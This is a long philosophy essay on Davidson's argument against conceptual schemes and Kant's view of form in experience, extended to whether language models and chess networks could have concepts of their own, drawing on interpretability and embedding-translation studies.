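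An experience that is accurate only if something is square already presents the world in a definite way, so its content is not the neutral content that Davidson attacked, even if it is non-conceptual. Non-conceptual content does conflict with Sellars's dilemma, which depends on the assumption that whatever lacks conceptual content doesn't present anything as being the case. Sellars gives good reasons to think that *knowing* a tie is green requires concepts, but much weaker reasons to think that a tie can't look green to someone who lacks them.

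### Where the concepts come from

These disagreements affect how we answer the question of whether the mind imposes concepts on experience. Quine still believes in something like imposition. In a passage that Davidson quotes, Quine proposes subtracting a person's sensory cues from that person's picture of the world. The remainder is "man's net contribution", and it shows how far we can revise our theories while keeping the same data.

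Davidson thinks we cannot subtract the mind's contribution from experience and be left with raw material, because we cannot describe any evidence apart from the objects it is about. Without raw material, the mind has nothing to impose a form on. But on his own account, the mind still helps determine which concepts we have. He says we find certain things similar because of how we are made, which is partly a result of evolution. Creatures that found other things similar would learn other concepts. They would sort the same dogs and fires differently, but their sorting would not create the dogs and fires or give them their features.

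McDowell holds that experience already involves concepts, so the mind does not have to add them. A birdwatcher acquired her concepts by growing up among people who already had them, and because of this she can simply see that a bird is there. She does not receive a patchwork of colour and then turn it into a bird, nor did she copy the concept of a bird from something she perceived without concepts. Critics worry that this makes the world itself conceptual, since what she takes in, according to *Mind and World*, is how things are. McDowell answers that facts can be thought but do not depend on anybody thinking them.

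If perception has non-conceptual content, experience does not need concepts to have its form. A block can look square to a baby who has no concept of a square. This counts against the view that the mind imposes concepts in perception, but the form might still come from the perceiver in some other way, as Kant held that space does.

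## How much of Kant's view survives

Kant held that the mind supplies space and time as the forms of perception and the categories as the forms of thought. Wang separates Davidson's argument against alternative schemes from his argument against neutral content. Kant allows no alternative to the categories, so the argument against alternative schemes has little effect on his view.

### One scheme without rivals

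If Kant is right, we will never meet people who make judgments about objects without using the categories, which are concepts such as substance and cause. He can therefore accept everything Davidson says about Plutonian. An untranslatable language would count against Kant only if its speakers made such judgments without the categories, and we could find that out only by interpreting them.

Davidson answers that if we can't say what it would be for schemes to differ, we can't say that there is only one. This works against someone who says that all human beings share a scheme but can't explain what a scheme is. But a claim can hold of everything even if no exception is conceivable. We understand that every triangle has three angles, for example, though we can't imagine one with four. Kant also makes a specific claim, that anyone who judges about objects must think of them as things that last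 through change and whose changes have causes. People can understand and argue about that claim without using the word "scheme".

Davidson makes general claims of the same kind. In "The Method of Truth in Metaphysics" (1977), he argued that people who understand each other must share a largely true picture of the world, so we can learn about the most general features of reality by studying those of language. He concluded, for example, that there must be events, because we need them to explain the way many ordinary sentences work. If he can argue this way about all speakers, he can't object to Kant's claim merely because it is about all thinkers.

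Kant's account of space and time is more vulnerable to Davidson's attack. Kant allows that other beings might perceive things in some other form, which does sound like an alternative scheme. Davidson could ask how we would ever tell whether they did. Kant agrees that we couldn't, and he thinks such beings would still need the same categories as we do.

Davidson's argument about fitting barely applies to Kant, who takes it for granted that truth is the agreement of a cognition with its object (A58/B82). Quine asks whether a body of sentences accounts for the evidence, but Kant proposes in the preface to the second edition that objects must conform to our cognition (Bxvi), so the fit runs in the opposite direction. Davidson may be right that "fits all the evidence" means no more than "is true", but this doesn't answer Kant's question of what something must be like for us to know it as an object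 at all.

### What the manifold is before synthesis

Davidson's argument about organising is more serious. He says we can organise only what contains several things, and Kant's manifold meets that condition because it is a set of elements. But Davidson also asks what the elements are, and Kant's first edition suggests two different answers.

At A120 Kant says that different perceptions occur in the mind scattered and separate, and that they need a combination the senses can't give them. This makes the manifold sound like a collection of separate pieces. Davidson can then ask what the pieces are. If Kant says they are glimpses of a roof and a door, or patches of red and brown, he has already applied concepts to them.

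Kant says at A99 that every intuition contains a manifold, but that we could not represent it *as* a manifold unless we distinguished the times at which one impression follows another. On this account, even telling the elements apart takes some synthesis. He adds in the second edition that the understanding cannot take apart what it has not first put together (B130). We therefore discover the elements by analysing a perception we already have, much as a listener may hear a chord and later learn to pick out its notes.

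If this is Kant's view, he has a reason not to answer Davidson's question, because Davidson is asking how we would tell the elements apart at a stage when nobody can. Davidson could treat this as an admission that, since nobody can say what was there before synthesis, we have no reason to suppose that anything was. Many recent readers of Kant would agree that there was nothing there.

### Aspects and ingredients

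We can distinguish the shape of a bronze statue from the bronze. The shape can't exist without some material, and the bronze always has some shape. But a sculptor who cast a horse had the bronze beforehand, as ingots, and could have cast a dog instead. Davidson's opponents need content to be like the ingots, because they say one scheme has given form to something that another scheme might have formed differently.

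We can distinguish a musical note's pitch from its loudness, and a singer can change one while keeping the other. But she doesn't start with a loudness that has no pitch and then add a pitch. Pitch and loudness are *aspects* of the note rather than *ingredients*, like the flour and eggs in a cake. Distinguishing two aspects requires only that we can tell them apart, but the dualism Davidson attacks also requires that the content could exist, or that we could identify it, without any scheme.

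Conant (2016), in *Why Kant Is Not a Kantian*, argues that Kant distinguished sensibility from understanding, and matter from form, without turning either distinction into a dualism. He thinks Kant's real target was a "layer-cake" picture of the mind, in which humans have the same sensory capacities as other animals, with reason added on top and the lower layer unchanged. If that were right, we could subtract reason from a human being and be left with an animal's perception. Conant compares human perception to an arm and an eagle's to a wing. Both are upper limbs, but adding feathers to an arm would not make it a wing.

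The comparison is good, but it supports less than Conant wants. Arms and wings contain the same three long bones, so limbs with very different forms can share a structure that we can describe in detail. Similarly, human beings and cats might share much of their perception, even if reason changes how perception works in us.

Engstrom (2006), in *Understanding and Sensibility*, explains how two faculties could belong to a single capacity for knowledge. He starts from two requirements. Anything I know must agree with everything else I know, and, at least for knowledge I get by perceiving, it must depend on the existence of its object. If I know that the kettle is boiling, this knowledge has to be consistent with whatever else I know about the kettle, and I wouldn't have it if there were no kettle. Engstrom connects the first requirement with the understanding and the second with sensibility.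 Neither is a part of my knowledge that I could have had before the other.

Tegtmeyer (2022), in *Knowledge, Objectivity, and Self-Consciousness*, calls the ingredient reading compositional and the aspect reading hylomorphic, from the Greek words for matter and form. He defends the hylomorphic reading against what he takes to be the usual view among Kant scholars and many philosophers of mind.

Kant's own definitions support the aspect reading. He defines "matter" as whatever can be determined and "form" as its determination (A266/B322). In a passage that *Matter in Mind* quotes, he says that the unity of our perceptions "is indeed the form of experience" (A110). On that description, form is the way perceptions are unified, not something we add to them. *Problems of Kantian Nonconceptualism* finds the same pattern in synthesis. It distinguishes the imagination's combining of what appears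 in space and time from the understanding's combining in thought, but holds that the first is impossible without the second.

Other passages are harder to reconcile with the aspect reading. Kant says that the form of intuition comes before all sensations and makes them possible as data of experience (A267/B323). He also says that a pure intuition, such as our intuition of space, can precede its object, but adds that it gets an object only from an empirical intuition, whose form it is. A defender of the aspect reading can therefore take "precede" to describe the order of explanation, not the order in time. This is harder to do with B145, where Kant says that we receive the manifold before the understanding combines it. The aspect reading gives Kant the better theory and fits most of what he says, but he does not keep to it everywhere.

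Davidson's argument works against treating scheme and content as separate ingredients, because he describes the dualism as one of "organizing system and something waiting to be organized". He has no good objection to treating them as aspects of one thing, since his own theory depends on a distinction of that kind. He calls a speaker's holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces", what the speaker means and what the speaker believes. An interpreter never finds either one alone, but Davidson still distinguishes them. He thinks interpreters can sometimes draw the line between meaning and belief in different places, whereas Kant thought he could separate form from matter exactly. Davidson's example gives Kant's readers a reason to doubt that the separation is exact, but not to give up the distinction.

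The aspect reading has a drawback for Kant, because form can be an aspect of experience without coming from us. A pebble has a shape and a material, but nobody had to impose the shape. To show that the mind is responsible for the form of experience, Kant still needs his premise that the senses never supply combination.

He could say that experience depends on both the mind and the world without dividing it between them. The area of a field 30 metres long and 20 metres wide depends on both measurements, but we can't say how many of its 600 square metres are due to its length. If experience is like this, Quine can't subtract the world's contribution to find "man's net contribution". But Kant also can't assign all the form to the mind and all the matter to the world.

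### Things in themselves as content

For Kant, synthesis combines representations. He never says that the understanding organises things in themselves into the world we know. If it did, they would be the neutral reality Davidson attacks. But Kant could hardly say this, because unity and plurality are categories, and the categories give us no knowledge of things in themselves. He therefore can't know whether there is one thing in itself or many.

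Kant has other reasons for positing things in themselves. He thinks it would be absurd to have an appearance without anything that appears (Bxxvi), and he holds that we have sensations because something affects us. Friedrich Jacobi objected in 1787 that Kant is not entitled to the second claim, since to affect something is to cause a change in it and Kant limits our knowledge of causes to what we can experience. *'Second Nature', Knowledge, and Normativity* (Norris, 2011) makes a similar complaint. Kant can reply that we may *think* of things in themselves as the ground of appearances without *knowing* how they ground them, which avoids a contradiction but explains almost nothing.

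*McDowell's Kant* quotes McDowell's charge that Kant tells two stories. In the first, about ordinary experience, we can't isolate what receptivity contributes. In the second, about how experience is possible, a reality beyond the senses acts on us, and receptivity does seem to make "an isolable contribution". If McDowell is right, the aspect reading holds only for the first story, and the dualism remains in the second.

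McDowell wants to keep the first story and drop the second. Norris doubts this is possible because he thinks Kant's claims depend on each other. That is true of Kant's system as a whole, but some of his arguments can be detached. Kant's discussion of the house and the ship, for example, does not rely on things in themselves. On Allison's reading there is no second story to drop, because things in themselves are not a second set of objects. Clarke (2016) likewise denies that Kant was dividing reality from illusion.

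Kant's claim that we can't know things in themselves might help his view survive. Broadbent (2010), in *Davidson and Conceptual Schemes*, argues that Davidson can't answer someone who says that schemes must fit a reality nobody can know. This seems right as far as it goes. Davidson can show that we can't describe such a reality, but its defender never claimed that we could. To prove that it doesn't exist, Davidson would need the premise that we can know about everything that exists, and his view that meaning is public doesn't establish this.

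A relativist gains little from Broadbent's point. Suppose an art dealer says that two very different portraits show the same person, and that nobody can know anything about that person. The dealer has no more reason to say there was one sitter than two. Someone who says that two schemes fit the same unknowable reality is in the same position. Kant is better off because he has only one scheme, so he doesn't need to show that two schemes fit the same reality. But he can't use things in themselves to explain why our experience has one particular order and not another, which content was supposed to explain.

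### Whether Davidson argues as Kant did

Kant's method was to start from something nobody denies and ask what makes it possible. Philosophers call this kind of argument *transcendental*. Andrew Carpenter, in a chapter of Malpas's collection *From Kant to Davidson* (2003), finds the same three stages in Davidson's later work as in Kant's.

| | Kant | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides accept | We have experience. | We communicate with each other. |
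| What this requires | The categories apply to everything we experience. | Speakers respond in similar ways to the same objects, and their simplest beliefs are mostly true. |
| What follows | Hume was wrong to treat causal necessity as a habit of ours. | We can't be wrong about the world in general. |

Davidson once called his argument about conceptual schemes transcendental, but when a critic later raised the question, he said he didn't know whether his arguments were transcendental. He also said he had described only one way to interpret a speaker and that there must be others. If that were all he had done, we couldn't conclude anything about what every speaker must be like. Carpenter replies that parts of the theory do state requirements for any communication. This is convincing for the shared responses involved in triangulation, but less convincing for the claim that most beliefs are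 true, because Bennett's objection to Davidson's use of charity still stands.

Barry Stroud argued in 1968 that transcendental arguments in general may show that we have to *believe* certain things in order to think or speak, without showing that those things are true. Simonelli considers Stroud's challenge to Davidson and tries to meet it by looking at how people point things out to one another in shared surroundings.

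Kant and Davidson take this further step in opposite ways. Kant holds that the categories make objects of experience possible, so what we must think about those objects is also true of them. According to Davidson, objects determine the content of our simplest beliefs by regularly causing them, so those beliefs are mostly true. As Carpenter notes, Davidson doesn't need Kant's idealism for this. But his argument also doesn't establish Kant's result, which was about particular concepts.

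Davidson's account of interpretation doesn't establish that every thinker needs the concept of a cause, which is one of Kant's categories. He holds that a person can have beliefs only by interpreting others, and that an interpreter works out what people mean from what causes them to speak. This suggests that every thinker needs the concept. In his example of the teacher and the child, however, both only have to *respond* to the dog and to each other. Davidson describes these responses in causal terms, but it doesn't follow that the child does.

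Carpenter thinks that Davidson's conclusions are in one way stronger than Kant's, because they also apply to creatures quite unlike us. Such creatures could talk to each other only if they found the same things similar. He adds that we could not interpret them if their responses differed too much from ours. This raises the problem of Plutonian again, since that language could be public among its speakers even if we could not interpret it. Davidson could say that we would never have grounds to believe in such a language, and Kant says much the same about beings who perceive things outside space and time. So neither fully excludes minds that we could not understand.

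Both also rely on a premise about the mind that an opponent may reject. Kant's is that all combination comes from us. Davidson's, according to Broadbent, is *interpretivism*, roughly the view that what people mean and believe is what an interpreter could in principle discover. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* makes the related objection that much of Davidson's philosophy starts from a view of the mind that nothing he says about interpretation supports. So Davidson cannot fairly dismiss Kant for assuming too much.

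### Two forms of imposition

The strong form of the imposition claim, that the mind gives structure to something that had none, does not survive. It requires something that exists before we structure it, and Davidson is right that nobody can describe such a thing.

Kant's example of cinnabar, a heavy red mineral, also counts against the strong form. If cinnabar were sometimes red and sometimes black, sometimes heavy and sometimes light, he says, the sight of red would never lead us to think of heavy cinnabar (A100–101). We can learn to connect the colour with the weight only because they regularly occur together. Kant argues that such regularity is possible only because appearances are subject to the categories. But the category of substance applies to black minerals as well as red ones, so it doesn't explain why cinnabar is red. The particular order we find must have some other source, so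 what we receive can't be entirely unstructured.

In its weak form, imposition is the claim that only what fits our concepts can be an object for us. This claim is substantial if it names particular concepts, such as cause or lasting substance, and says that nobody could know an object to which they did not apply. Otherwise it can sound trivial, since we can't think about anything without using the concepts we have. Davidson gives us no reason to reject the weak form. He accepts something similar, because he thinks that our simplest words and thoughts can be about only things that two people can both respond to.

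But the weak form does not imply that the mind puts the structure there. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who fishes with a net with two-inch holes and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. The scientist can know before he looks that everything in his catch will be longer than that, but the net did not make the fish long. Similarly, the concept of cause might determine what we can know as an object, and the things we know might still have causes whether or not anyone has the concept. Kant wanted to rule this out, but to do so he needs his unproved premise about combination, which Davidson gives us no reason to accept.

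## Whether a language model could have a conceptual scheme of its own

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It is a neural network, a large system of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train it on a huge collection of human writing. The network predicts the next piece of text, called a token, and after each prediction a procedure adjusts the connections to make the correct token more probable. Inside the network, each token becomes a long list of numbers, called a vector, which every layer recalculates using the surrounding text. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, note that developers of conversational models then train them further on people's rankings of their answers.

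A language model writes fluent English, so by Davidson's test of translation it seems to share our conceptual scheme. Its scheme can look unlike ours because nobody chooses its vectors by hand, and most of them mean nothing to a person who looks at them.

### A world within the model

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argued in "The Computational Search for Unity" (2024) that a language model has a world of its own. As Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, presents it, her argument adapts Kant's idea of synthesis and runs roughly like this:

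1. To produce meaningful language, a system must combine many representations into a unified whole.
2. A language model does this with its vectors, so it produces real language and not just an imitation.
3. A model doesn't sense anything, so its words do not refer to things outside it.
4. So the whole that a model puts together is a separate world, not a picture of ours.

In Fazi's example, a model can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian word "mare", but it can't connect either with childhood summers by the Mediterranean. In her reply to Denson, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, she says that the unity she describes belongs to a structure and not to a conscious subject. She does not claim that a model has a self or thinks as people do.

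Kant offers little support for the conclusion. On his view, two people who each combine their perceptions of a house perceive the same house in the same space, so combining perceptions does not give each of them a private world. Kant would instead conclude from the premise that a model senses nothing that it has no objects to know, in our world or in another, because he held that thoughts without content are empty.

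Arai and Tsugawa defend something close to Fazi's third premise. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory that a sentence's meaning depends on its role in inference. For instance, someone who says that Rex is a dog is committed to saying that Rex is an animal. If meaning consists in such connections, a language model's sentences could have meaning without standing for anything outside the model. But the model learned these connections from human writing, so the theory gives us no reason to think that the model's meanings differ from ours.

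Denson replies to Fazi that her "world within" is a conceptual scheme, and that Davidson's argument applies to it. We can understand what models write, and they translate well between human languages. When a model invents a book that doesn't exist, we recognise the mistake because we take most of its other sentences to be about familiar things. Denson also explains that the model's words could be about those things because human beings serve as its senses. The people who wrote the training texts had seen cats and seas, and their beliefs together shape what the model writes, even though training does not preserve each person's beliefs.

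A historian who knows Napoleon only from documents can still refer to him, because the documents trace back to people who met him. This supports Denson, though the historian, unlike a model trained only on text, has also seen other people.

Denson responds to the objection that a model's real scheme lies in its vectors and that its English is only a surface. He grants that we can't translate the vectors into English, but he denies that this is a failure of translation, because we have no reason to think the vectors are a language. We don't expect to translate a brain's electrical activity into English either, and we don't conclude from this that brains have a rival scheme.

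Denson argues more convincingly that a model has no separate world than that it refers to ours. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, and Denson admits that we usually interpret a model without supposing that it holds anything true. A strict follower of Davidson might conclude that a model trained only on text means nothing by its words, and that its readers supply the meaning, as they would if waves happened to leave a poem in the sand. Even if that were right, it would not follow that the model has a world of its own.

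### Fazi's reply

Fazi argues that Davidson mischaracterised the philosophers he criticised. Kuhn rejected the label "relativist" in 1970 and later limited incommensurability to local failures of translation. Feyerabend thought people could overcome failures of translation through practice and immersion. Fazi also objects to Davidson's assumption that understanding requires translation, an assumption Sankey had already questioned.

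Fazi is right about Kuhn's later view, but that view doesn't help her, because it requires rival vocabularies to overlap. Her claim that humans and machines "share no common experiential ground" is far more radical than the one she defends on Kuhn's behalf.

Fazi also reinterprets hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models produce. She says these are errors only for human readers, and that from the model's perspective, its outputs are true as long as they cohere with its own encodings. When we exchange text with a model, she writes, there is "no shared ontology to assume here, only shared tokens."

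Suppose a model writes that the Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1921 rather than 1919. If the sentence is true in the model's world and false in ours, then truth depends on the scheme, which is the relativism Fazi says she rejects. If the sentence is about the actual treaty, it is false, and the model's words concern our world. Fazi could avoid both results by saying that the sentence fits the model's internal patterns without being true or false. But she would then be describing a mechanism that works consistently, like a tide clock, rather than a second world.

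Fazi distinguishes the machine's world, the human world and a third that the two come to share. She compares models to visitors from another planet, who would approach us from their own world even if we learned to communicate. But the visitors' planet would be in the same universe as ours, and they could show us where it is. Their world would be different only in the sense that their surroundings and way of life were different. Denson can accept that models differ from us in a similar way, since he himself calls them radically alien.

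### Images and tools

Fazi's premise that a model has no contact with the world is most plausible for a model that handles only text. Many current models also take in images and sound. Many can search the web, run programs and use other software, and receive the results as new input.

A photograph of a flooded street depends on the street, not just on what somebody wrote about it. If I show a model the photograph and its output describes a red car under water, the model and I are both responding to the same car, and I can correct the description if the car is blue. This is much closer to Davidson's example of the teacher, the child and the dog than an exchange of text alone is. Tools add another kind of contact, because a program that the model writes and runs may crash no matter how well it coheres with the model's encodings.

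Fazi could reply that a photograph also reaches the model as numbers, and that the model has never stood in a flooded street. But the street reaches us through light and nerve signals, and Davidson denied that such causal intermediaries cut us off from the things we talk about. The model may well lack anything like our experience of a flood, but that does not show that its words are about a different street. However, causal contact alone does not prove that a model means anything, just as it does not prove that a thermostat does.

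### Alien content

A model could share our world and still have concepts that we lack. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that artificial systems might have *alien content*, which no human language expresses. They claim only that such content is possible, not that they have found any.

In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed a computer system medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records. The system identifies a crucial factor, and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would need only a new name. Or it might cut across categories such as disease and violence, so that no expression in our language picks it out.

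Cappelen and Dever consider the objection, based on Quine and Davidson, that radical interpretation would always give us a translation. They reply that we might recognise that a system was sorting things into categories and still find that none of our categories matched its own. That seems right, but translation would then have failed only in part. We would know that the system was classifying patients, birds and weather, and we could look at further examples to learn what they had in common. If the system claimed that this common factor shortens lives, its claim would be true or false of people we can identify.

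Cappelen and Dever suggest that we could introduce a new word, "gloobish", for the factor. If this word just means "having the feature that makes the system's red light flash", it lets us mention the category without understanding it. They would prefer a word that means the feature itself, but they think it is unclear how we could come to use one. People usually acquire an expert's word by deferring to the expert, and we may not be able to defer to a computer system.

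Cappelen and Dever's other reply to Davidson is that radical interpretation can't begin if a system has no beliefs or desires. Davidson would agree, but he would conclude that there was nothing to interpret. They therefore need another reason to say that the system has content. They recognise the danger of attributing content too freely, and illustrate it with a joke about a man who claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because of where its quartz crystals are. To exclude the rock, they propose asking what attributing content is for. We attribute content to people partly to explain and assess what they do, and nothing that the rock does needs such an explanation.

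Cappelen and Dever apply this idea to an imaginary system that helps run the world economy. Its outputs are obscure, but we learn that it plays simulated games and that stock markets react to it in certain ways. We might best explain its success by interpreting its outputs as probability distributions over strategies in those games. This gives us a reason for attributing content to the system that does not start from translation, which is what Davidson asked the relativist to provide. But "probability distributions over strategies" is an English phrase, so Cappelen and Dever have explained the supposedly alien content in English, much as Whorf did with Hopi.

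Cappelen and Dever imagine a harder case, in which a map-making system redesigns its methods until its maps combine space, time and politics in ways that nobody can follow. If we gave these maps to a delivery robot and it always reached the right address, we would have good reason to say that the maps carried information about the streets, even if we could never read them. This example shows that Davidson's argument doesn't exclude every kind of content that we can't translate. But his argument was about languages, whose sentences can be true, and the maps might be no more like sentences than a pigeon's sense of direction is. The maps also guide the robot through the same streets that we use, so they don't offer a rival to the truth about those streets.

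Cappelen and Dever add that we can sometimes make sense of content without translating it. "Ouch" expresses pain, whereas "I am in pain" reports it. The two differ in meaning, but a listener can learn much of what she needs to know from the report. We might find similar ways to relate a system's outputs to our sentences.

### Whether looking inside a model helps

Davidson's interpreter must work from what people say and do. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with David Lewis's 1974 version of radical interpretation. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from those facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody knows that much about a human being, but developers can record nearly everything that happens inside a neural network, so Chalmers thinks interpreting one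 is closer to a practical task.

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running list of what a system takes to be true and what it aims at. He uses these terms broadly enough that a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, so he can set aside whether such systems have minds. He also says that a log might have to include propositions our language can't express, and that we might need new notation for them.

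Chalmers discusses an experiment that shows what internal evidence can add. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They then trained *probes*, small additional networks, to identify what was on each square from the first network's internal activity. The probes were often correct. When a square held a black piece and the researchers altered the activity so that it corresponded to a white one, the network produced moves that fit a white piece there.

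A probe, however, can detect only what a researcher trains it to detect. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers got very different results from the Othello network when they described the game in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

Suppose that two networks always make the same moves, but one keeps track of the pieces by colour and the other by whose they are. Davidson's interpreter would find no difference between them, but Lewis's could discover that they classify the pieces differently. Internal evidence can therefore help identify a system's concepts when its behaviour isn't enough, which weakens Davidson's claim that nothing could force us to attribute a difference to concepts. But both classifications are easy to state in English, and anyone who knows which player has which colour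 can convert one into the other.

Davidson thought that no test could detect a radically different conceptual scheme without translation, and evidence from inside a language model does not provide one. Researchers work out what a pattern of activity represents by comparing it with features of the world they can already describe, or by altering it and seeing how the outputs change. If a pattern matched nothing they could describe and had no effect they could understand, they would have no reason to call it a concept. This is the same problem that Davidson raised about untranslatable speech.

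Friedman and Duede argue that we need to look at a system's behaviour even to decide whether it believes something. A lawyer may *accept* that her client is innocent, and build her case on it, without believing it. Belief and acceptance can both guide what she says in court, and both have to be reasonably consistent with her other views. To tell them apart, we would have to change the evidence or the stakes and see whether she still treated the claim as true. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too crude to distinguish the two in a model.

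This is a good objection to anyone who relies on probes alone, but Chalmers also lets an interpreter use facts about a network's inputs, outputs and surroundings. He needs the facts about surroundings if what a thought is about depends partly on causes outside the thinker, as in Davidson's porcupine example. In that case, we could not always work out what a model represents, even from a complete record of its internal activity.

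### Translating between models without a dictionary

Researchers have compared the internal vectors of different models. An *embedding model* turns a passage of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. But two embedding models usually give the same passage unrelated vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could learn to convert one model's vectors into another's without being given any passage that both models had encoded.

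To see how this might be possible, imagine two maps of one country. Each map marks the homes of a different million people with dots, neither has any place names, and one is upside down. No dot on one map matches a dot on the other, but we could line up the maps by finding the densely populated cities. The converter similarly has to rely on the overall arrangement of the vectors. Jha and colleagues trained it to meet four main conditions:

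1. A vector converted into the other model's form should be hard to distinguish from that model's genuine vectors.
2. The vectors of both models should also look alike in a common form that the converter uses as an intermediate step.
3. A vector converted into the other model's form and back should end up close to where it started.
4. Passages that were similar to each other before conversion should remain similar afterwards.

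For each pair of models, they trained the converter on a million passages encoded by one model and a different million encoded by the other. They then tested it on new passages. A conversion succeeded if the result was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other vectors in the test (usually 8,191).

| Test | Success rate, from the worst pair of models to the best |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia text, like the training passages | 82–100% |
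| Tweets (800 passages) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–100% |
| Converting to or from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text | 0–72% |

Some of the text models were built on the same type of base network, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without any conversion. The first row of the table is more impressive for models built on different base networks, because their unconverted vectors almost never matched and the converter still succeeded at least 82% of the time. The converter needed a lot of text, though. For one pair of models, the success rate fell from 92% to 1% when the researchers cut one model's share of the training passages from a million to 10,000. A later paper, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), does the same task with linear transformations, a simpler kind of conversion that can rotate or stretch a set of vectors but not bend it.

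The experiment supports Davidson against anyone who infers different concepts from different vectors. The lists of numbers looked unrelated, but a program found a systematic way to convert one set into the other. It had less help than Davidson's interpreter, who can see the circumstances in which people speak, such as whether it is raining. The converter did badly on medical records, but this does not favour Kuhn. It had trained on questions and Wikipedia text, so we would expect it to struggle with medical records, just as an interpreter who had heard people talk only about the weather would struggle in a hospital.

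But this was an easy test for Davidson's view. All the models encoded passages written by people, so their vectors had a common subject matter from the start. The experiment also matched vectors with other vectors and did not compare a model's concepts with a person's. It therefore leaves open Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that a model might have a concept that no human language expresses.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

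A chess program provides a better test of that suggestion, because it need not learn from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, but it still acquired some familiar concepts. The technology news site The Decoder describes an earlier study in which researchers found that AlphaZero first learned the values of the pieces, and then learned a lot about openings in a short time.

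In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human chess players did not have. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for vectors that might represent concepts, then filtered them for novelty and teachability. A vector had to fit AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games, and it had to help another network learn to choose AlphaZero's moves from examples. The researchers gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts and showed them the moves AlphaZero preferred. All four grandmasters improved when tested on new puzzles.

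Four players are not many, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. If the grandmasters did learn new concepts, they learned them from examples without being given definitions, much as Kuhn's physics students learn what "force" means. Davidson can reply that a shared board, shared rules and the shared aim of winning made the lessons possible, because the grandmasters could see which moves AlphaZero played and look for the reason. The new concepts also created no conflict about truth, because the rules of chess determine whether a move leads to a forced win. The result therefore supports Kuhn's account of how people acquire concepts, but not the idea that AlphaZero and the grandmasters play in different worlds.

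The teachability filter removed concepts that another network could not learn from examples, which are the ones a defender of alien content would most like to know about. The grandmasters' success shows that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many others they could never learn.

A study of another chess program seems to suggest that such a program may have many concepts that humans lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level and has the same general design as a language model. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". But the lower scores might only mean that the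 deeper layers encode familiar concepts in a form that the researchers' methods did not detect. To show that a layer contains an alien concept, someone would have to find out what the layer responds to, as Schut and colleagues tried to do with AlphaZero.

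## Whether a model's concepts come from its training data or its own organisation

AlphaZero learned how much each chess piece is worth without studying any human games. Those values may have come from the games it played, or its construction may have led it to sort positions that way. The same two explanations are possible for a language model that treats cats and dogs as similar.

This sounds like the old question of whether the mind imposes concepts on experience. The training data correspond to content, and the scheme corresponds to everything on the network's side, including its *architecture* (the number of its units and the pattern of their connections), its starting *weights* (the initial strengths of those connections, usually random), and the training method. Someone who traces a model's concepts to its data then resembles an empiricist, and someone who traces them to the network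 resembles Kant.

### Where the comparison fails

Content was supposed to exist before anyone applied a concept to it. Training text doesn't fit that description, because the people who wrote it had already sorted the world into cats, debts and treaties. This is why Denson could argue against Fazi that their beliefs shape what a model writes. Photographs are closer to neutral content, because a camera applies no concepts. But people chose what to photograph, and anyone can describe an image file before a network processes it by listing how red, green and blue each point is, whereas those who believed in neutral content could give no such description of it.

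The network also fits the role of scheme badly, because a network with random weights has no concepts. If a trained model has concepts, the data and the network produced them together, so the concepts can't also be one of the two contributors.

A model's training data and its untrained network exist separately before training combines them. A developer can store them separately and combine either with something else. Davidson objected to the distinction between scheme and content because nobody could identify the content apart from a scheme, so his objection doesn't apply here. He also never denied that beliefs have causes both inside and outside the believer, so evidence that a network's architecture affects its concepts would not count against him.

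The distinction between training data and a model's own organisation as causes of its concepts is partly a matter of convention. A *convolutional* network is built to apply the same small detectors at every place in an image, so it can recognise a cat in the left corner after seeing cats only on the right. Developers can get much the same result from a plainer network by changing its training data instead, adding shifted copies of each photograph.

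### What changes, and what share

An experiment can show what would change if we trained a network on different data, but the question of what share of the model's concepts is due to the data often has no answer.

Suppose we train networks to tell apples from pears. In dataset A, every apple is red and every pear is green. In dataset B, both fruits come in both colours. Network 1 blurs its images and network 2 keeps the fine detail. We then test each network on black-and-white photographs, where only shape helps and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

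| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 50% | 60% |
| Network 2 | 60% | 90% |

The best model scores 40 points more than the worst. If we start from the worst and change the data first, the data add 10 points and the network then adds 30. If we change the network first, it adds 10 points and the data then add 30. We could average the two orders and credit each with 20 points, but the four results don't make that split correct.

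The American geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the general argument about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). He points out that if two men each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and bricks. Similarly, we can't say how many inches of a plant's height come from water and how many from fertiliser.

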